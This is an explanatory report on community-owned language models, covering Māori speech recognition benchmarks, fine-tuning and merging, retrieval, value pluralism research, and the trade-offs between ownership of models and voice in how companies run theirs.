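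The available error rates for Māori come from different tests. ElevenLabs, which sells the Scribe recogniser, published word error rates on FLEURS, a public collection of recordings in which people read translated Wikipedia sentences aloud. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) used recordings mostly or entirely from the same collection, but its figures appear to be character error rates. Character error rates are lower than word error rates for the same transcript, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

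| System | Word error rate | Character error rate | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | 8% to 10% | Not published | Te Hiku's own |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 15.6% | Not published | Public |
| Google Gemini Flash 2 | 42.3% | Not published | Public |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 36.5% | 17.2% | Public |
| Whisper, tuned by Singh and colleagues | Not available | 10.1% | Public |
| Meta MMS | Not available | 9.0% | Public |
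| Meta Omnilingual ASR, largest version | Not available | 7.8% | Public |

Whisper's word error rate is about twice its character error rate. If that ratio also holds for Meta's newer system, Omnilingual ASR, that system gets roughly 17% of words wrong on the public recordings. Te Hiku's error rate is lower, but its recordings may be easier. Te Hiku's model was probably more accurate than Whisper, because a difference in recordings is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It has not been shown to be more accurate than Omnilingual ASR, and commercial recognisers have probably improved since ElevenLabs published its table.

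Even Whisper may be good enough for some purposes. The Waikato researchers tried it on short recordings and a Māori television programme, judged the results very good and saw no need to fine-tune it. However, they based that judgement on reading a few transcripts and did not count errors.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's open speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. It had a lower error rate than Whisper large-v3 in 65 of 81 languages. In a broader test, it got no more than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages. The average error was 18% in languages with under ten hours of transcribed training speech, and many small communities would therefore still need to improve it.

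A community can adapt a speech recognition model to its language without training it. One version of Meta's model takes up to ten transcribed recordings as examples each time someone uses it. In 32 languages that Meta had left out of its training, the character error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. Fine-tuning also works with little data. Singh and colleagues used public collections that contain only about ten hours of speech for many languages, and cut Whisper's character error rate in Māori from 17.2% to 10.1%.

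Public tests miss some faults that matter to Te Hiku. Its recogniser used to drop text when a second person began speaking, a fault that tests made of single sentences would not reveal. The station's specialists therefore built a 60-minute test from radio news that includes a presenter and interview clips. Singh and colleagues did not test dialects, and they warn that models tuned for one language may do worse when people switch between two, as many Māori speakers do.

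Te Hiku could check whether its own speech recogniser is still better than Meta's Omnilingual ASR without giving up any data. It can download Meta's model and run it on the station's test recordings, including those of speakers who pronounce "wh" as "h". If Meta's model did better, the station could fine-tune that model on its archive, much as it built its first recogniser from Mozilla's model.

### What fine-tuning can cost in general ability

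Extra training on Māori text impaired the ability of the Waikato researchers' model, InternLM2, to chat. Even after they retrained it to chat, it mostly translated requests instead of answering them. Asked in Māori for an example of an endangered animal, it replied, "Give a specimen of a type of animal that is likely to die." A version of Llama 2 that the researchers tuned on Māori stated that the governments of India and Asia had arranged the Treaty of Waitangi. These were small, early models, and much of their training text was machine-translated.

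Zamir and colleagues avoided most of this damage. When they included English in the Chichewa training mixture, Gemma's average on English tests barely changed, from 65.2 to 65.3. It fell slightly, to 64.6, when they used only unedited Chichewa web text. But an average can hide losses on individual tests. When they trained the pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma on more Māori text, its average in Māori rose from 44.9 to 51.8, while its score on Māori maths problems fell from 58.4 to 52.0. The maths test has 250 problems, so part of that drop could be chance.

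To produce the final chat models, they combined three sets of weights:

M = G + a(I − G) + b(E − G)

G is the pretrained model, I is its maker's instruction-trained version, and E is the version trained on the small language. I − G is the change from instruction training, and E − G is the change from language training. The trainer chooses a and b, which set how much of each change goes into the merged model M. Merging works because all three models started from the same weights, and it needs no further training.

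Merging suits a community that mainly wants fluency. It is riskier for one that wants to change the model's norms, because I − G contains the maker's style of advice and its refusals as well as the ability to follow instructions. Zamir and colleagues see keeping the maker's safety behaviour as an advantage. But a forum that had trained its model to recommend leaving a violent partner might find that merging brought back the cautious advice it had trained out. Lowering *a* would weaken that advice, but it could also make the model worse at following instructions.

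### Long, technical and high-stakes work

Small models are especially disadvantaged in long agentic work, where a model uses other software to carry out many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%. Agents can correct some mistakes, but a weaker model is also less likely to detect them. Small models have the same problem with long programming jobs, since one wrong line can stop a program from working.

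A community loses little by using a commercial model for tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas, because few communities have norms about them. Its main concern would be keeping private files away from the company.

Medical and legal questions are harder to hand over to a commercial model. A member who asks about a parent's cancer treatment needs accurate facts, but the community may also have norms about who should hear the diagnosis first and who takes part in the decision. The small Māori-trained Gemma got fewer than half of the exam questions right, so it is far too unreliable for advice about medicines. A commercial model is likely to give much better information about the treatment, but its advice may be written for a patient who decides alone. Even the best models make mistakes, so the member should also see a doctor, whichever model they use.

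### What members are likely to use

Members of a tribe can already use ChatGPT, which writes fluent standard Māori. The tribe's own model might offer the local dialect and stories that no company has, but someone who wants help with a tax form will probably use whichever chatbot gives the better answer. The Waikato report uses the term "ChatGPT reo" for grammatical but culturally inauthentic Māori and warns that it could displace the way people speak.

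A local tool may not replace a global one even when it works better. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, called it unacceptable that global companies still lag in pronunciation. Te Hiku has its own synthetic voice, but drivers who use Google Maps still hear Google's.

A community's norms have the most effect where the community chooses the software. A forum's moderation model checks every post, including those that members wrote with ChatGPT. A tribe can decide which model runs on its website, in its archive and perhaps in its schools, and people who use those services will get that model whether or not they prefer it.

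The tribe has much less influence over what members ask in private. It can train its own model never to tell a sacred story, but another company's chatbot may still tell it if the story was in that chatbot's training data. A norm about giving advice likewise affects only the people who ask the tribe's model. For private use, the tribe's chatbot has to be good enough for members to choose it, while a tool for searching an archive may only have to work.

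### Adding local rules to a large model

A community can also keep using a large model and control part of its input, most simply by writing its principles into the prompt that accompanies each question. Anyone who can edit a document can change these principles, and the change takes effect at once. But prompts worked poorly when commercial models had to recognise comments that Reddit communities valued, and long instructions add to the token bill. A chatbot company can also replace the model, and its own rules generally take priority over a customer's.

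Another method is retrieval, in which software splits the documents in the community's archive into chunks, finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the model's prompt with the question.

The Waikato researchers tried retrieval after their fine-tuned models gave poor answers. They supplied Māori documents and told several models from 2024 to answer only from those. One document explained that a korowai, a type of cloak, keeps the wearer warm and shows prestige. When they asked what a korowai is for, Llama 3.1 8B answered "He tiakareti", which means "chocolate". Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, gave reasonable answers. The search software was part of the problem, because it had been built for more common languages and did not seem to cover Māori. Current models would probably do better, but a community should still check that the software finds the right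 passage before concluding that the model is at fault.

Retrieval is better than fine-tuning for enforcing norms about who may know something. The archive's software can check who is asking before it releases a passage, so a family's story could be available only to that family. A fine-tuned model can't reliably do this, because everyone who uses it uses the same weights. The community can also withdraw a document from the archive in seconds, whereas removing it from a trained model may require training the model again. However, if the large model runs on a company's servers, the company receives every passage that the software retrieves, so sacred material would have to stay out of such a system.

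For languages with very little text, Zamir and colleagues use software to translate questions into English for a large model and translate its answers back. In Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, this improved accuracy by about 14% compared with asking the model directly. They recommend this method for languages with up to five million words of usable web text, which would include most of the smallest languages. A community could own the translation software, although the version in the study used GPT-5 to polish its output. But the advice would still come from an outside model working in English, and translation could make it sound local.

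Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a community more influence over the judgement itself. Small models, each trained on one community's text, generate comments on the user's question, and a large model uses these comments to write the answer. The large model can draw on all the comments or follow the one from a chosen community. For example, a comment from a small model trained on r/relationship_advice might recommend that the user leave the relationship, and the large model could explain how to do so safely and where to get legal help.

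Feng and colleagues found that large models' answers generally reflected the small models' comments. They were also able to add a small model for a community that the others represented badly. But most of their small models represented broad political or cultural groups, and no self-governing community had approved them. A large model's answer might also soften a comment that conflicts with the large model's training. The forum could check for this by comparing the small model's verdicts with the final answers, especially on posts where the two models give different verdicts on their own.

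| What the community adds | What it can change or switch off | What the large model's company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt | The principles, at any time | Replace the model, override the principles or close the account |
| Retrieval from an archive | Any document, and who may see it | The same, and see the passages it receives |
| A translator | The translator, if it owns one | Replace the model that forms the judgement |
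| A small advising model | The adviser, by retraining or removing it | Ignore its advice after an update, or end the service |

If the large model is open-weight and runs on the community's own machine, its maker can't do any of these things to that copy, but whoever runs the machine can. The community therefore still needs rules about who may edit the prompt or turn off the adviser. The same model could also act as the adviser, writing a comment with the community's LoRA switched on and then the full answer with it switched off. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real community, but it would need little more memory than the model alone.

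A community that rents a commercial model can still keep its principles, archive and advising model in its own files, so it can connect them to another company's model if it needs to.

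## Whether many locally owned models add up to value pluralism

Some supporters of local models think they would benefit society as well as the communities that own them. If every tribe, congregation and forum had a model that followed its own norms, AI systems taken together might reflect many defensible sets of values rather than one dominant set. This goal is called value pluralism, and the argument that local ownership can achieve it has four premises.

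1. Reasonable communities differ in their values.
2. Widely used models flatten those differences.
3. Communities are entitled to tools that fit their norms.
4. Ownership is the surest way to get such tools and keep them.

Few people would dispute that communities have different norms. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fairness, which can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. People are already asking chatbots for advice while their communities differ in these ways, even if some philosophers are right that the differences would disappear if everyone had enough information and time to reason.

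### Whether widely used models flatten values

The second premise needs more evidence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Meta researchers, compared people's preferences with the answers of 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

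Most of the requests tested two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey: traditional and religious versus secular and rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. When the models wrote their own answers in English, nearly all scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as far in that direction as the lowest-scoring models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

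Each person's score on a dimension is based on only about seven choices, so some of the spread between people is due to chance. The models' scores average over more requests, which makes them look more alike. The study therefore probably overstates how much more people vary than models do, but chance doesn't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

The models could express other values when asked. Only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included at least one that expressed traditional values. This rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers "that represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned towards a particular value on the usual answers barely changed, but GPT-4o judged that models fine-tuned on the varied answers expressed it better than the originals in 70% to 90% of comparisons. A community collecting preference pairs could use the same one-line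 request to generate the answers it shows its members.

The researchers collected their Community Alignment dataset this way, gathering 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Despite the name, the dataset records individuals' preferences, and no self-governing community took part as a group.

Later studies support parts of the premise. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas about topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. The prompts represented users from ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the answers averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey scores for the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points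 more collectivist than the survey score.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to old stereotypes in the training data. Giving every country the same advice could also produce it, because Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the lowest. The advice wasn't uniform, though, since the models changed it considerably when users named their country. The size of the average gap means little, because a 3 for a piece of advice doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 3 on a survey about divorce or religion.

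Changing the language of a prompt can shift a model's answers without bringing them closer to the speakers' values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured where 11 models placed the political middle on 14 topics. The middle moved with the language of the prompt, but no language leaned consistently to one side. Grouping languages by how similar their results were also bore almost no relation to the groupings on a standard map of civilisations.

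Whether different models give the same answers is less clear. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests. Answers from different models scored 71% to 82% similar in meaning on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study has no human answers for comparison. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this. Both studies mostly concern ideas and wording, such as metaphors for time. A model could produce original metaphors and still have values that a community objects to.

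Medical dilemmas test values more directly. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, although a study this small could miss a moderate difference. But when asked repeatedly, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, including many that divided the physicians. Everyone who uses a hospital's chatbot therefore gets the same model's priorities, without the different view that a second doctor might offer.

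Popular models lean towards certain values by default, and each one tends to repeat its own answers, though they can express other values when someone asks. This evidence gives communities a reason to change a model's defaults, but it doesn't show that they have to own the model to do it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether many local models would produce pluralism depends on the kind of pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds.

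- A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- It has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from whichever permitted viewpoint someone specifies.
- It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a certain population does. If 70% of a congregation would tell a couple to see a minister before separating, the model gives that advice 70% of the time.

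A single-community model comes closest to steerable pluralism, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) classifies models fitted to separate organisations the same way. But a single-community model is fixed on one viewpoint, so it isn't pluralistic by itself. A collection of such models is steerable if users can choose among them.

| Kind | One community's model | Many such models together |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Only if the community trains it to present a range of views | Only if users consult several models or software combines them |
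| Steerable | Follows one viewpoint | Yes, if each model is faithful and users can choose |
| Distributional | Only if training preserves the proportions of members' views | Only if each model does this and larger communities count for more |

A community could also aim for Overton pluralism among its own members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures that would help to check this:

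coverage = supported views the model presents ÷ all views people support

validity = supported views the model presents ÷ all views the model presents

Suppose a community's members hold four defensible views on when a child may refuse to attend services. If the model presents three views, one of which nobody holds, its coverage is 50% (two of the four views held) and its validity is 67% (two of the three views presented). The community may not need a large model to do better, because *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives.

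Distributional pluralism is harder, because training tends to narrow the spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared older models' answers with people's survey answers, before and after the models' instruction training. On questions answered by people in Japan, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and the human answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that instruction-trained models are harder to steer with examples in the prompt, and offers a training method that largely avoids this loss. An earlier experiment with American party preferences showed that local fine-tuning can narrow the spread further by exaggerating the majority's share.

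Many local models could represent society worse than one model. Suppose ten communities of equal size each split 60 to 40 in favour of the same answer to a question. If each trains its model on its majority's answer, all ten models agree, and 40% of people have no model that shares their view. Now suppose five communities favour one answer by 90 to 10 and the other five favour the opposite answer by the same margin. Half the models give each answer, and only 10% of people disagree with their own community's model.

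Local ownership adds the most variety when the differences between communities are larger than the differences within them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country it covered. A congregation may be much more uniform than a country because people join it for beliefs they share, but this may not be true of a large tribe, since most members are born into it.

### The case for local variety

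Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name, compare society to a patchwork quilt. In their view, courts, customs and negotiation let communities with lasting disagreements live together without first agreeing on one set of values. They conclude that AI developers should stop looking for a single correct set of values and let communities shape the systems they use.

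They also argue, on practical grounds, that a chatbot with no information about whether it is in a library or a casino has to behave as if it were in the library. One assistant for everybody will therefore be bland almost everywhere, however capable it is. An assistant for comedy writers, by contrast, can risk an offensive joke that would be unacceptable from technical support.

Leibo and colleagues' case for letting communities customise AI within wider social limits supports local norms more than it supports full ownership. They suggest that the base model's provider could maintain the basic safety rules, and a community could customise a rented model in this way if the provider allowed it. They also argue for spreading decisions among many authorities, which is a better reason to want ownership, since a provider that can overrule every community has the final say.

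Indigenous arguments start from a people's right to govern itself. Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding the next digital divide* that the 575 tribal nations recognised by the United States government have authority over how they use AI and who may use their data, because each has authority over its internal affairs. In Native Business Magazine's *Tribal Leaders Sound Alarm Over AI Threat to Sovereignty Rights*, Karaitiana Taiuru calls data "the equivalent of our land and our natural resources". On this view, a tribe is entitled to control its model even if the model gives the same answers as ChatGPT and adds nothing to society's variety, so a company can't satisfy the claim just by making a fairer chatbot.

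The third premise is stronger for tribes than for most other communities. An online forum or a congregation can appeal to freedom of association, which protects its right to train a model but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for one. American tribes can also appeal to the federal trust responsibility, a legal duty to protect their lands, resources and self-government. Gray and colleagues argue that this duty requires the government to respect tribes' decisions about AI. Respecting a decision still costs much less than funding a model, so the premise supports a tribe's right to build a model more firmly than a right to funding for it.

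### Dissenters and harmful norms

A model that protects a community from outsiders' values may impose the majority's values on its own members. A young member of a tribe who disagrees with the elders about marriage may get a more sympathetic answer from ChatGPT than from the tribe's chatbot. Local hosting can also make it harder to ask sensitive questions in private. Someone asking about leaving the faith may trust a distant company more than a cousin who runs the community's server.

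Supporters can reply that members remain free to use other models, that a local model can present disputed matters as disputed, and that the community can stop keeping records of conversations. These replies work best for adults with their own phones. They are weaker for children whose school uses only the local model, or for people who can't leave the community without losing family and home.

The rule for combining members' judgements matters too. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules ranging from maximising average satisfaction to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Suppose three members score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer wins on average, by 6.3 to 5.7, but the second wins if the rule is to maximise the lowest score. A community could use this rule for questions that mainly affect a minority, but one person who gives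 extreme scores could then block an answer that everyone else wants.

Some community norms harm people. A congregation might train its model to tell a beaten wife to stay with her husband, or to encourage members to harass people who have left the congregation. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to put some viewpoints off limits, such as hate speech. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that the process for setting such limits should be public, respect rights and be open to challenge.

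A base model's maker can't reliably enforce those limits on a community that holds the weights, because the community can train the model's refusals away. Laws against violence, harassment and neglect still apply, but they usually take effect after the harm. This is a real drawback of ownership, but keeping the company's defaults isn't automatically safer. On r/relationship_advice, the commercial models were slow to recommend leaving an abusive partner, and the forum's own norms would have protected the user better.

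Leibo and colleagues reject the charge that their approach makes every norm as good as any other. They say people can study which institutions prevent destructive conflict and strengthen those, without first agreeing on a universal morality. That is a reasonable answer about conflict between groups, but it is less help to a member whom a peaceful, stable community treats badly, because there may be no open conflict to manage. Protecting that person requires some rights that hold in every community. A tribe may fairly ask to help write those rights, because states have often used supposedly universal standards against Indigenous peoples.

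### Separation and unequal means

If everyone consulted only a model that shared their community's norms, people might hear less from those who disagree. Nobody appears to have measured whether local models have this effect. It should be limited because community members already belong to several groups and use commercial chatbots. A local model can also explain other people's views while still following its community's norms.

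Software could also show users several communities' models side by side, much as Modular Pluralism feeds comments from such models to a large model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that an interface can reduce this variety to a single voice, and suggests showing users distinct voices that they can challenge. But the communities would have to let outsiders query their models. A tribe that keeps its model private to protect sacred knowledge adds a choice only for its own members. It could offer outsiders a second model trained only on public material, but it would then have to maintain both.

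Local models may also have more in common than their owners realise. If fifty communities fine-tune the same Qwen model, their versions may all inherit its leanings on subjects that none of the communities covered in training. Using different base models would reduce this risk, but the communities could no longer save money by sharing one.

Small and poor communities may not build their own models. The Cherokee Nation has more than 450,000 citizens and 59 staff in its technology department, but a language group with a dozen elderly speakers lacks the staff and time to check thousands of examples. Gray and colleagues add that secure models are expensive to build and maintain, and that servers on tribal land need a large initial investment. If only richer communities build models, the variety among those models will reflect which communities had money as well as which had distinctive values.

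Shared servers, free training software and public grants can lower the cost. Gray and colleagues suggest that tribes form a consortium to negotiate with AI companies, which would also spread the legal costs. Community members would still have to say what the norms are and judge the model's answers. The smallest communities may be able to produce only a short list of principles and a list of forbidden material, and a rented model can use both.

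### Ownership and voice

The alternative to owning a model is voice, a say in how large companies' models behave. A company might consult a community, sign a contract with it, or let the public vote on principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI. Voice can affect the chatbots that members already use in private, which ownership can't. If a company agreed not to let its model tell a tribe's sacred stories, the restriction would apply to everyone who used that model.

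The weakness of voice is that the company usually makes the final decision. If a billion users each had one vote, a tribe of 50,000 would hold 0.005% of the votes. Voice therefore works best for requests that barely affect other users, such as correcting a place name or leaving out a story. A tribe is much less likely to persuade a company to change its general advice on marriage, which millions of other people also use.

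Ownership can also be weaker than it sounds. Grohmann (2026), in *Reframing Impact Sovereignty*, describes technology companies that sell "sovereignty as a service" to governments. They install a data centre in the country but keep ownership of it. A community with a server in its own hall would be in the same position if a vendor held the passwords, the weights and the right to switch it off.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that governments don't need complete technological control to act independently, and that treating all dependence as weakness is counterproductive. A small community that rents a model but can switch suppliers gets some of the protection of ownership for much less money. But switching doesn't help if every supplier rejects the norm the community wants its model to follow.

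The differences are clearest when the company and the community disagree.

| Disagreement | What ownership secures | What voice secures |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes its model's advice | The community's copy stays as it was | A chance to object, or a remedy if a contract forbids the change |
| The company considers a norm unacceptable | The community can train its own model to follow it, within the law | A hearing, after which the company can refuse |
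| The company's chatbot reveals a private story | Nothing, beyond keeping the story out of the community's own model | Possibly a block on the story, if the company agrees |
| The company ends the service | The community can keep running its copy | Notice or compensation, if a contract provides it |

A signed contract is much stronger than a consultation. Gray and colleagues recommend that agreements state exactly how a company may use tribal data and what the tribe can claim after a breach. Their paper comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank that receives money from Amazon and Microsoft, but the recommendation would put tighter limits on such companies.

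A right to refuse would be stronger still. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets out the principle of free, prior and informed consent, under which Indigenous peoples decide about activities that affect their lands, resources or cultures. Open Sovereignty Lab's *Digital Colonization and Consent* asks whether consent to an AI system can be informed if the vendor can't explain how the model uses tribal data. The declaration isn't a treaty, so a tribe generally needs a national law or a contract to enforce the principle against a company.

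Some norms require neither a new model nor a company's cooperation. The Cherokee Nation built a legal research assistant with Microsoft Copilot and adopted its own policy on using AI. Its leaders resolved not to use AI to replace human work or purely to save money. The tribe can enforce that rule among its own staff without Microsoft's agreement, because the rule governs when people use the model and doesn't require changing the model's answers.
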